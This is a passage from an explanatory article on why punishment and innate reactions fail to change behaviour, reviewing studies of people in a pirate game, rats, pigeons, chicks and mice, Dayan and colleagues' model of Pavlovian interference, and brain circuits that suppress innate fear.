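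Rats can't do that, and the researchers had already found a similar division in rats. They modelled the game on an experiment reported in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019). They gave 48 hungry rats two levers, each of which earned food about every 30 seconds. Over six daily sessions, about once a minute, pressing one lever also set off a ten-second warning signal that ended in a brief shock to the feet. The other lever set off a harmless signal.

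Fifteen rats sharply reduced their pressing on the lever that brought shocks. The other 33 pressed both levers somewhat less, much as rats do when shocks come regardless of their behaviour. A signal warning of shock reduced pressing by a similar amount in both groups, which suggests they were equally afraid of it. The two groups had also worked equally hard for food before the shocks began.

The researchers concluded that the 33 rats had probably failed to connect the lever with the shock. They acknowledged that the rats might instead have learned the connection but been unable to hold back. That inability would have to be specific to the punished lever, because the same rats held back when they heard or saw the warning signal.

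### Explaining the rule

If false beliefs cause people to keep losing points, correcting those beliefs should stop the losses. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 404 students. After the students had played three rounds with the pirates, the researchers told them which planet attracted the pirates and showed them a diagram of the sequence. The students had to pass a quiz on the rule before playing a final round. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure with 267 paid participants from 24 countries, recruited online.

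Participants fell into three groups in every experiment. "Sensitive" players learned from experience to avoid the pirate planet. "Unaware" players avoided it only after the explanation, and "compulsive" players continued to use it heavily even then. Here, "compulsive" describes only this pattern, not its cause.

| Experiment | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, delay varied | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
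| 2023, chance of punishment varied | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| 2023, chance varied but average loss equal | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |
| 2025, chance varied but average loss equal | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

Among the players who had not learned to avoid the pirate planet on their own, about 64% avoided it once they knew the rule, both in the 2023 experiments combined and in 2025. The rewards from the planets and the losses from attacks stayed the same, so the new information was enough to change their behaviour. More practice is an unlikely explanation, because these players had not improved over the previous three rounds. This is stronger evidence than the match between beliefs and behaviour in 2021.

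In one experiment, the ship appeared 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds after the click that caused it, and the delay made no significant difference to how many players ended up in each group. A learner that relied only on eligibility traces should have found the longest delay harder, because players clicked about 47 times a minute before the pirates arrived, and at that rate they would have made two more clicks during the 3 seconds. They must have been using something other than recency, at least over such short intervals.

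The rarity of attacks mattered more, with players more likely to be compulsive when a click had a 10% chance of bringing a ship than when the chance was 40%. Rare attacks also took fewer points in total, so the researchers ran another version in which players faced either a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points or a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss per click was the same, but players still avoided the pirate planet less when attacks were rare and severe. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues compare this with speeding, which seldom has a noticeable bad consequence on any one trip.

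The researchers excluded 371 of the 775 students who took part in 2023 for failing attention-check questions or answering too quickly or too slowly. The remaining players are therefore less likely to have lost points through carelessness, but they may not be typical.

### Habit, weak dislike and love of reward

Zeng and colleagues also tested other explanations for the losses, including habit. Players clicking out of habit might be unaware of how they divided their clicks, or might know of a better division and fail to use it. After each round, the researchers asked players how they had divided their clicks and which division would have earned the most points. In all three groups, both answers closely matched what the players had done. This is evidence against habit, although people may come to approve of whatever they have been doing.

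The groups also did not differ in how much they disliked losing points. Their liking for rewards differed slightly, but group membership accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and the researchers judged the ratings similar. All three groups came to dislike the pirate ship, so they had learned what this warning meant. Before the explanation, only the sensitive players had clearly learned which planet brought the ship.

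False beliefs only partly explain the compulsive group's behavior. After the explanation, these players still put some blame on the safe planet, even though they had passed the quiz. Many revised their beliefs and their ratings of the planets, but they changed their clicks much less than the unaware players did. They also still described their own division of clicks as the best one. Zeng and her colleagues therefore attribute the problem to how these players turned their beliefs into decisions.

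It is unclear why this happened. The researchers suggest that compulsive players had less reason to look for a better strategy. Among players with a 20% chance of punishment, those who turned out to be compulsive had gained an average of 272 points in the last round before the explanation, while the unaware players had lost 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation between the two groups. The researchers also suggest that compulsive players may have discounted an explanation that conflicted with what they already believed.

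Six months later, 128 participants in the 2025 study played again, with the pirate planet newly chosen at random. The same three groups appeared, and most people were in the same group as before. Their original group was the best predictor of their new one, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Questionnaires on habits, mental flexibility and drinking did not improve the prediction.

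### Taste, sickness and shock

Players had no prior reason to suspect one planet more than the other. Animals do seem to suspect some causes more than others when the outcome is sickness or pain. The psychologist John Garcia came across this bias while studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but drank normally from glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected they were reacting to a slight taste of plastic.

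In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some rats sick with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others shocks to the feet. They later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been sick avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

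Both groups had experienced the same possible causes at the same moment, so eligibility traces can't explain the difference. The taste can't simply have been more noticeable either, because the shocked rats would then have avoided it too. The bias depended on the combination of cue and outcome. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a particular size, and sick rats avoided pellets with a particular taste.

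However, Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the 1966 experiment had no control groups. This was a serious gap because the rats might not have connected the cue with the outcome at all. Instead, sickness might make rats wary of any unusual taste, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. Shock made rats warier if it came immediately before the test but not if it came five minutes earlier, and the effect of sickness was gone after six hours.

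Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these temporary effects could not explain. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received either a shock or an injection that made it sick. The next day it received the other treatment, so every rat in these groups had experienced both shock and sickness. In a test four days later, rats avoided the light if it had been paired with shock and the taste if it had been paired with sickness. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

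This bias is probably innate, because it appears in rats only one day old. Adult rats might have learned it from a lifetime of meals, since taste predicts later stomach trouble better than sight does, so Domjan and his colleagues tested newborn pups. The pups could not yet see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard floor in place of light and noise. The pups connected sickness with taste and shock with the floor. They could still have learned something in the womb.

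Animals can also connect a taste with sickness that begins four to six hours later. Researchers have not found learning over such long delays in other situations. If a trace fell to 0.8 of its size every minute, almost nothing would remain after an hour. The psychologist Sam Revusky proposed that the bias itself lets animals learn over long delays. A rat sees and hears a great deal between a meal and an illness, but if it can connect the illness only with tastes, there are few possible causes to choose from. But the newborn pups had the bias and still learned to avoid the taste only when the injection came immediately, not half an hour later. The bias may therefore help with long delays without being sufficient for them. Rozin and James Kalat (1971) argued that both abilities are adaptations to the problems of feeding, and that learning need not follow the same laws elsewhere.

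Taste aversion also comes closer to changing a drive than extinction or punishment does. In one of Miller's experiments, rats that had become sick after tasting a sweet solution later showed disgust at it by gaping, wiping their chins and shaking their heads. Rats that had received shocks after tasting it did not. Sweetness is normally rewarding without training, so learning had apparently made a primary reward unpleasant. But the change was to the response to a particular taste, not to hunger itself. The homeostatic theory holds that animals use taste to estimate what food will do for the body. On this theory, the rats had revised their estimate for one food and would still benefit from eating another.

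### Preparedness

The American psychologist Martin Seligman had a similar experience in 1966, when he began to vomit about six hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise, one of his favourite foods. *This Week's Citation Classic* (Seligman, 1980) recounts that the sauce tasted foul to him afterwards, but he developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates. He soon learned that stomach flu was going around and concluded that the sauce was not to blame, yet he still disliked it thirteen years later. The unaware players in the pirate game, by contrast, changed their behaviour when they learned the true cause.

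In 1970 Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared animals to learn some connections more easily than others. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that he ranked connections by how much training they require. An animal may learn a prepared connection, such as taste with sickness, from a single experience. It learns an unprepared one through repetition, and a contraprepared one with great difficulty or not at all. The proposal extends Garcia's finding into a general claim that no outcome is equally easy to connect with every cause. It also gives a reason for the differences, since an animal that blamed its food for sickness would have been more likely to survive.

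One weakness of the preparedness idea is that it can be circular. If researchers call a connection prepared because animals learn it quickly, preparedness can't also explain why they learn it quickly. The idea needs independent support, such as the results from newborn pups or a prediction about a species based on what it eats. Seligman hoped that researchers would compare species and environments in this way. By 1980 he considered his article a failure, because researchers often cited it but still looked mainly for similarities.

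Critics also questioned the evidence. Larsen and Hyde (1977), in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, pointed out that some experiments had compared a new taste with surroundings that never changed, and animals seldom learn about constant features of a place. Other experiments had presented the taste together with a light or noise, so the rats might have learned about the taste and ignored the rest. Larsen and Hyde avoided both problems in an experiment with 24 rats. For half the rats, a clicking sound accompanied drinking only on days when they would be poisoned, while the taste of the water stayed the same every day. After ten poisonings in 20 sessions, these rats drank as much on clicking days as on quiet ones. Rats for which the taste was the signal soon learned to drink less when they tasted it.

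The result supports Seligman, although each version of the test had only six rats and longer training might have produced some learning. It also showed that even a connection rats are prepared to learn can fail to form when the outcome is inconsistent. The water given to the rats in the clicking groups had a distinctive taste every day, and they got sick after drinking it half the time, but they kept drinking it.

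### Misplaced blame and strong drives

A punishment can fail because the learner blames it on the wrong cause, even when the drive behind the behaviour is no stronger than usual. A dog that raids the kitchen bin at noon and is scolded at six may learn to fear its owner's return but still raid the bin the next day. The kind of punishment also matters. In Miller and Domjan's experiment, a shock after a sweet taste gave rats no measurable aversion to the taste, so painful consequences may make an animal afraid of the place where it eats without making the food less attractive. However, other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock under different conditions.

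Misplaced blame differs from the failure in the earlier example of eating under a penalty, where the agent knew eating would be penalized but ate anyway once it was hungry enough. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering the same food from a source that carries no penalty. An animal that knew what caused its punishment would have good reason to switch to that source, however hungry it was, while one that had blamed something else might keep using both. The experiments with planets and levers included such an alternative.

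The game also differs from many situations in which a drive is strong because players have an alternative. They could give up the pirate planet and still earn points, but a hungry animal may have only one source of food. Losing points also doesn't hurt, and no one needs them to live. The game shows that misplaced blame can keep a punished behaviour going in attentive people who dislike the punishment, but not how often this happens with hunger, fear or craving. Zeng and colleagues say the game's relationship to decisions outside the laboratory is still undetermined.

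The rat experiment is more relevant to survival drives because the animals were hungry and the shocks were painful. Two thirds of them still failed to single out the lever that brought the shocks. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues think the proportion was so high partly because shocks were infrequent, but they note that rats seeking drugs have persisted despite punishment that followed their actions more closely. The researchers suggest that drugs may make it harder to identify the cause of a punishment. Alternatively, those rats may have known the cause and wanted the drug enough to accept the shock.

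## Animals that keep an instinctive response although it costs them food

A hungry animal can lose food that it knows how to get, even when nobody punishes it, because a signal for food may trigger an innate reaction, such as pecking or rooting, that interferes with the action needed to get the food. The animal need not be mistaken about what caused the loss, because the reaction is Pavlovian and so does not depend on whether it brings food.

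### The Brelands' raccoon and pigs

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) is the classic description of this problem. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals in Arkansas for zoos, fairs and television commercials. In 14 years they trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They considered the business a success, but they kept running into failures that their theory of learning did not predict.

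The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon for a display in which it would drop coins into a metal box in return for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin. When the Brelands added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins per reward, it rubbed the coins together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing grew worse although it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

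Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick at first, but over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, root them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the rooting.

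The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". Trained behaviour gradually gives way to an innate behaviour that serves a similar purpose, in these cases getting food. Pigs root for food in the ground, and a raccoon's rubbing may help it remove the shell of a crayfish. They also trained chickens to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About 20% of the chickens started dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, much as a chicken breaks open a seed pod or kills an insect.

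These are trainers' accounts of failures, which the Brelands picked "more or less at random" from a larger number. They describe a single raccoon and don't give the number of pigs. They had no comparison animals that handled coins unconnected with food, so perhaps pigs would root at any object of that size. The capsules caused trouble mostly once they began to roll, which suggests that movement mattered too. A pig that rooted its coins still got food after it had delivered them all, so the food might have rewarded rooting by accident. The Brelands thought this unlikely because rooting delayed the food. They had a commercial interest in training that worked, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failures.

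Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process resembled Pavlovian learning. Before the food arrived, the animals had begun to respond to previously meaningless objects with behaviour closely linked to food. On this interpretation, a pig rooted at a coin because the coin had become a signal for food. That would explain why the rooting appeared only after many rewards, and why the pigs' hunger, which was as strong as ever, made it worse even though rooting kept them from eating.

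### Pigeons that cancelled their own food

Pigeons peck at lights that signal food, even if nobody has trained them to. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins repeatedly lit a small disc (a key) and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whatever the pigeon did. According to the review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most started between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not reliably come before food, did not reliably peck.

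In 1969 Williams and Williams changed this procedure so that if a pigeon pecked the lit key, the light went off and no grain came. A pigeon that did nothing would get all the food. Because no peck was ever followed by food on the same trial, the experiment largely rules out accidental reward, a possibility that complicates the Brelands' cases.

Most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than pigeons do when pecking loses them no food. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) write in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that only one bird collected more than 90% of the available food. In their computer simulation of the other birds, the simulated pigeons lost almost half of the 50 rewards in each session by pecking, but kept doing it. Most of the real pigeons had no earlier training with the key, so they were not simply continuing a habit that had once been rewarded. Psychologists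 call the effect negative automaintenance and have also found it in rats and rabbits.

A second experiment by Williams and Williams confirmed that pigeons pecked the key only if food followed the light at least some of the time. In a third, they added another key that lit up at the same moment but had no effect when pecked. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to the harmless key and so got more food. When the researchers swapped the two keys' roles without any signal, the pigeons soon switched to the newly harmless one. A key that stayed lit all the time was much less attractive. Pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available, but it did not draw their pecks away from a key that lit up just before food.

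Consequences therefore affected where the pigeons pecked but did not stop them from pecking. The birds could have switched keys without knowing which pecks lost them food, because the harmless key was also the better signal of food and they may have preferred it for that reason. Food followed the harmless key whether or not the bird pecked it, but followed the other key only if the bird left it alone.

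Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long the pigeon's beak stayed on the key. Pecks that cancelled food were almost all shorter than 20 milliseconds. Rewarding pigeons for short pecks did not change how often they made them, whereas reward did affect long pecks. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and that food stimulates them directly. If so, short and long pecks are different actions, and only long pecks are sensitive to their consequences.

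Sanabria and colleagues ran a procedure similar to Williams and Williams's 1969 experiment, but their pigeons' pecking fell sharply, to a level not significantly different from what remains after ordinary extinction. Their key stayed lit for a fixed time even if the pigeon pecked it, whereas Williams and Williams turned theirs off at the first peck. This may partly explain the different results. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds also differed, since the one pigeon in the 1969 experiment that succeeded in withholding pecks behaved like those in the later study.

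### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Pecking was unnecessary in the pigeon experiments, but an animal normally has to walk up to food to eat it. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built an alley in which a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. He tested 40 hungry chicks, starting when they were a few days old. For half of them, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. For the control chicks, it moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking toward it.

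Suppose the cup starts 7.6 centimetres in front of a chick in the first group. If the chick walks 5 centimetres towards it, the cup retreats 10 centimetres and the gap grows to 12.6 centimetres. If the chick walks 7.6 centimetres the other way, the cup follows for 15.2 centimetres and catches up with it. A control chick can reach the cup by walking forward, but has to walk 15.2 centimetres instead of 7.6.

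Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. In some groups only the cup moved, while in others the walls around the chick moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| Cup and surroundings | 22% | 94% |

The control chicks succeeded with a moving cup, so the movement alone did not explain the other chicks' difficulty. Those chicks were still interested in the food, since they chased the cup, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched off the motor at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

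The chicks that encountered only a moving cup improved at first and then got worse. They had learned to walk to glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, and to turn and eat there. Later they began to turn too early. Once a chick was facing the cup, it ran after it, which drove the cup away. Like the Brelands' pigs, these chicks had performed the right action before their reaction to food began to disrupt it.

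One chick in the harder condition succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, looked at the wall above the cup and stepped sideways until the glitter tape was straight ahead, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it still chased the cup like the others, so it had found a way to avoid triggering the approach response without losing it.

Hershberger attributed his results to how animals control what they see, rather than to competition between innate and learned behaviour. In his view, an animal chooses what it wants to see grow larger, and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. When the effect of movement is reversed, each correction increases that difference and so prompts further correction. One chick became afraid of the cup after it had hit him several times, and his attempts to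 escape also failed, which fits this explanation. However, flight may also be innate, so the case does not rule out competition between innate and learned behaviour. The chicks had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages, and older birds with more experience of walking might have adapted better.

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) instead groups the chicks with the pigeons and the Brelands' animals, as cases in which a natural reaction to food interferes with a more profitable choice. It also cites dogs studied by Wolfgang Köhler, an early researcher on animal problem-solving. The dogs saw food on the other side of a curved fence. They ran around the fence and ate if he released them far enough away, but if he released them close to it, they ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it.

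### A model of the competition

An ordinary reinforcement learning model predicts that a pigeon will learn not to peck the key. Holding back brings food and pecking does not, so the value of holding back rises and the simulated bird does it more often. Dayan and colleagues added to this model a Pavlovian influence that pushes the bird towards pecking whenever the light predicts food.

The model has three learned quantities. One is the value of holding back, q(hold), another is the value of pecking, q(peck), and the third is v, the average reward that follows the light. The Pavlovian influence has a weight, ω, between 0 and 1, and learned action values get the remaining weight. The bird compares two scores:

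score for holding back = (1 − ω) × [q(hold) − v]

score for pecking = (1 − ω) × [q(peck) − v] + ω × v

The term ω × v is the push. It grows with the reward that the bird expects, and it appears only in the score for pecking, because pecking is the pigeon's innate reaction to a food signal. The probability of holding back is then:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × difference))

The difference is the score for holding back minus the score for pecking, or (1 − ω) × [q(hold) − q(peck)] − ω × v. The number μ determines how consistently the bird chooses the action with the higher score.

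Suppose that food is worth 1, and the bird has correctly learned that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. Let μ be 5 and ω be 0.8. The learned advantage of holding back then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the push depends on v:

| Reward expected after the light (v) | Learned advantage of holding back | Push towards pecking | Chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 73% |
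| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.376 | 0.2 | 0.301 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% |

Behaviour settles at the values in the third row. A bird that holds back on about 38% of trials gets food only on those trials, so it expects a reward of about 0.38 after the light. That expectation drives the instinctive response just strongly enough to keep the bird holding back 38% of the time. It loses the food on the other 62% of trials even though both of its action values are correct. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8, it would hold back on about 95% of trials. With a weight of two thirds, it would hold back on exactly half, whatever the value of μ.

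Losing food by pecking can't eliminate the bird's push to peck. Each lost reward lowers the bird's expectation of food, which weakens the push. The bird then holds back more often, so food follows the light again and the push recovers. In ordinary extinction, food stops following the light altogether, so the expectation (v) falls to zero and the push disappears. This agrees with the second pigeon experiment, in which pecking depended on the light being followed by some food.

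The model can also reproduce the odd effect of hunger on the Brelands' pigs. Doubling the value of food crudely represents a hungrier animal. When the innate reaction has a weight of 0.8, this lowers the chance of holding back from 38% to about 34%, because the innate push grows faster than the advantage of the better action. At a weight of 0.2, the animal holds back even more reliably. Greater need therefore helps an animal whose learned values are in control but hinders one whose innate reaction dominates. This assumes that hunger immediately raises the value of a food signal, as sodium deficiency did for the rats that suddenly wanted salt. Dayan and colleagues describe the general question as still under debate.

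Food is equally rewarding to both parts of the model, but the Pavlovian part can respond with only a few fixed actions, mostly approach and withdrawal. In the model, a pigeon that forfeits its grain is still as hungry as before and does not want something else more.

Dayan and colleagues chose the weight themselves, and they acknowledge that researchers had little data on many of the model's details. The equations do not explain why pigs take months to start misbehaving. The paper suggests that a trained animal at first plans its actions and can foresee that the innate reaction will lose it food. With practice, it relies more on habit and becomes less able to resist that reaction. Researchers could test this by damaging the brain areas that support planning or habit, but the paper reports no such experiment. A simpler possibility is that the coins became stronger signals of food as they were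 repeatedly paired with it.

Lesaint and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which one part plans ahead and another assigns value to individual objects. The second part explains the switch between keys, because the harmless key keeps more of its value. The model produces birds that keep pecking when this part has a large weight, and birds like those Sanabria and colleagues studied when the weight is small. Rats differ similarly when a lever signals food, with some approaching the lever and others going to where the food will arrive. But Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand so that its output resembled results they already knew, so its fit shows only that individual differences could explain the conflicting findings.

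### Signs of the same conflict in people

In experiments by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, many people also had difficulty learning to withhold a response in order to get a reward. They were doing a go/no-go task, in which a person learns from feedback whether to respond to each signal or do nothing. Lesaint and colleagues cite these experiments, and use this kind of evidence to support their model's assumption that a promising signal favours action over inaction. The human response is much less specific than a pigeon's peck, since pressing a button to get food is not innate. If the same mechanism is responsible, the innate part must be a broad tendency to act when a reward seems likely.

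By the same logic, a signal of loss should encourage people to withdraw or stay still, making it harder for them to learn to act to avoid the loss. This prediction is less certain than the one for rewards because, as Dayan and colleagues point out, reward almost always triggers approach, whereas an unpleasant event can trigger withdrawal, freezing or even attack. They mention squirrel monkeys that tended to bite a restraining leash more when researchers punished them for biting it. Biting may be a reaction to pain, in which case the punishment itself triggered it.

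Dayan and colleagues also apply their model to temptation. They simulated an agent heading for food in a maze, then switched on a light that it associated with food in another part of the maze. When the Pavlovian tendency to approach the light had moderate weight, the light diverted the agent from some starting points. When the weight was large, the agent went to the light first from almost anywhere. They compare this to someone on the way to work who stops at a bakery for a cream bun, or chooses a route that passes it. Economists often explain such lapses as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. On the Pavlovian account, a dieter may value the diet as much as before, but the sight of the bun triggers approach. This account doesn't explain every case of impatience, because people also favour immediate rewards in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

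If the model is right, training could reduce these lapses by lowering the weight of the innate reaction, without making food any less rewarding. Dayan and colleagues think that evolution may largely fix this weight, but that any flexible part should depend on how useful such reactions have been in a particular environment. They also suggest that willpower may be effortful planning that overrides the simpler reaction. The pigeons that stopped pecking may have had a low weight from the start, so their behavior doesn't show whether training can change it. Researchers could test this by giving them a new light that signals food. A trained bird should be slower than an untrained one to peck the new light if training lowered the weight in general, but just as quick if the bird learned only to avoid the old key.

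## Innate fear and pain

An animal can flee from a predator without ever having been hurt by one. A dark disc expanding on a screen above a mouse looks like a bird diving at it, and most laboratory mice run for shelter the first time they see this "looming stimulus". In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues, 2022), 44 mice that had lived alone for two to seven days fled on 125 of 132 trials.

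This response fits the working sense of "innate" because no reward or punishment had taught the mice to flee, but it takes time to develop. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, whose eyes had opened only a few days earlier, did not escape. They still moved slowly, and four froze, so they may have noticed the threat without being able to run from it. The response also depends on how adult mice are housed. In the experiments by Lenzi's group, mice that had lived together in a large pen fled on 58% of trials, compared with 94% for mice that had lived alone in the same kind of pen.

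### Mice that learn to stay

Experience can stop mice from fleeing a threat, but it works slowly if they can reach a shelter. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) found that mice with an open shelter often kept fleeing over many presentations of the threat and several sessions. This is probably because a mouse that runs into its shelter doesn't find out what would have happened outside.

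Lenzi and his colleagues had therefore used a partition to keep mice in the area under the screen. They showed each mouse 24 discs, one every 40 seconds, starting with a faint disc and gradually increasing the contrast. They then removed the partition and tested the mice with the ordinary dark disc. The 59 mice fled on 6 of 177 trials, or about 3%, and never froze. Even four mice first tested two weeks after the training stayed where they were on all 12 trials.

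Recent escapes apparently made it harder for mice to learn that the dark disc was harmless. Some mice saw three discs before the training and fled from all of them. If this happened less than 12 minutes before the training, they later fled on 13 of 18 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for mice that went straight into training. The mice that had fled beforehand had seen more discs in total, so they should have fled less if only the number of discs mattered.

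The trained mice had learned to ignore the disc but were still motivated to avoid other threats. They retreated from a live cricket, which was new to them, about as often as untrained mice did. A burst of noise in the place where they had been trained made them flee on 11 of 12 trials.

### What changes in the brain

Mederos and her colleagues adapted this procedure to find out where in the brain the learning happens. They used light to switch particular groups of cells on or off, and after training they counted how often the mice fled from 6 to 10 high-contrast discs.

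Escape depends on the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that can trigger flight from a looming threat without the cortex. The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region deep in the brain, receives signals from the eyes. Most of its cells inhibit other cells, including some in the superior colliculus. Both regions also receive signals from the higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that combine what an animal sees with information about its surroundings and past experience.

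| What the researchers did | When | Mice (controls) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced the higher visual areas | During learning | 7 (6) | The mice kept fleeing |
| Silenced the higher visual areas | After learning | 8 (6) | The mice still stayed |
| Silenced the connections from these areas to the vLGN | During learning | 11 (8) | The mice kept fleeing |
| Silenced the connections from these areas to the superior colliculus | During learning | 6 (8) | The mice learned to stay |
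| Silenced the vLGN | After learning | 9 (7) | The mice fled again until the light went off |
| Destroyed the vLGN cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas | Before learning | 11 (7) | The mice fled more than controls |
| Activated those vLGN cells | Without any learning | 6 (same mice, light off) | The mice fled less |

Untrained mice fled just as readily when the researchers silenced their higher visual areas, so the instinct does not need these areas. Mice need them only while learning that the disc is harmless. After that, they need the vLGN to keep from fleeing.

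Recordings from the vLGN showed what had changed there. In nine mice, the researchers found 520 cells that responded to the disc. After learning, 29% of these cells responded more strongly, 58% responded about the same and 13% responded less. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excited were among those whose response grew. Mederos and her colleagues propose this sequence:

1. The disc appears, and signals from the eyes and the higher visual areas together excite a group of vLGN cells.
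2. This leads to the release of endocannabinoids, messenger molecules that the brain makes itself and that act on the same receptors as cannabis.
3. The endocannabinoids weaken the inhibition that these vLGN cells had been receiving from other cells, and the change lasts.
4. The next time the disc appears, the vLGN cells respond more strongly and inhibit the superior colliculus, so the mouse doesn't flee.

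Experiments with drugs support the second and third steps. After training, mice fled more if the researchers had blocked endocannabinoid production in the vLGN (6 mice) or the receptor that endocannabinoids act on (7 mice) than if they had injected only salt water (13 mice). Blocking endocannabinoid production in untrained mice did not change their escapes, so the drug had not simply made mice more fearful. A drug that activated the receptor caused a long-term drop in fleeing even without training. Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter, in *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, that he was very surprised that the change occurred in the vLGN.

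### Inhibited or erased

These results are strong evidence that learning inhibited the instinct without erasing it. The trained mice fled again while the researchers silenced the vLGN and stopped fleeing when the light went off. They had no new experience of danger in between that could have taught them to flee. The circuit that turns the sight of a looming disc into escape must therefore have survived the training, so the word "overwriting" in the paper's title is misleading.

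Silencing the vLGN might, however, make any mouse more likely to flee, whatever it has learned. Mederos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to avoid it by targeting the cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas. But they destroyed those cells before training and activated them in untrained mice, so neither experiment tested the effect of silencing only those cells after learning. This leaves some doubt about whether the vLGN stores the memory, but much less about whether the instinct survived, because removing inhibition would not have restored escape if training had destroyed the escape circuit.

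Another experiment suggests that the change can be more durable than ordinary extinction. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) showed mice looming discs on six consecutive days in an arena without a shelter. Afterwards, 14 trained mice no longer froze or took shelter when the disc appeared, while 8 mice that had spent the same time under a blank screen still did. The trained mice still showed little fear three weeks later, and other trained mice showed little in a different room with a new smell, floor and wall pattern. Learned fears often return after extinction when a few weeks pass or the animal is moved to a new place.

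The researchers then restored the fear with a single session that paired the disc with a foot shock. The next day, the ten mice in this group froze when they saw the disc, but they did not run for shelter. Shock without the disc did not restore the fear in 12 other mice. The restored fear seemed to have a different basis in the brain. Activity in the superior colliculus had fallen during the training and stayed low even after the mice started freezing again. The restored freezing depended on cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. When the researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active when the mice first saw the disc, the mice no longer froze. Silencing these cells had not affected the original innate fear.

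These mice may have learned a new fear of the disc, so the return of freezing is poor evidence that the original instinct had survived. Conway and colleagues think a memory of the first fear helped, because pairing shock with a disc that only darkened, which had never frightened mice, did not make nine other mice fear it. But mice may be predisposed to connect an approaching object with pain, as rats are to connect a taste with sickness. In that case they could learn the new fear quickly without help from the old one.

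The low activity in the superior colliculus could reflect either strong inhibition from the vLGN, which would suppress the response only while it lasted, or a permanent loss of the response. Researchers could tell these apart by training mice as Conway's group did, waiting three weeks and then silencing the vLGN. If the mice fled, the instinct would have survived weeks of apparent fearlessness. The existing evidence favours inhibition, because the mice escaped again in the one experiment that directly reduced it.

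### Treating a fear of heights

People also learn to ignore things that frightened them at first. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025), Mederos gives the example of children who come to enjoy fireworks. Her colleague Sonja Hofer says that humans have the same brain pathway, although the team was still planning to study it in people. Most of the human evidence comes from treating phobias, which are only partly comparable to a mouse's fear of a looming disc.

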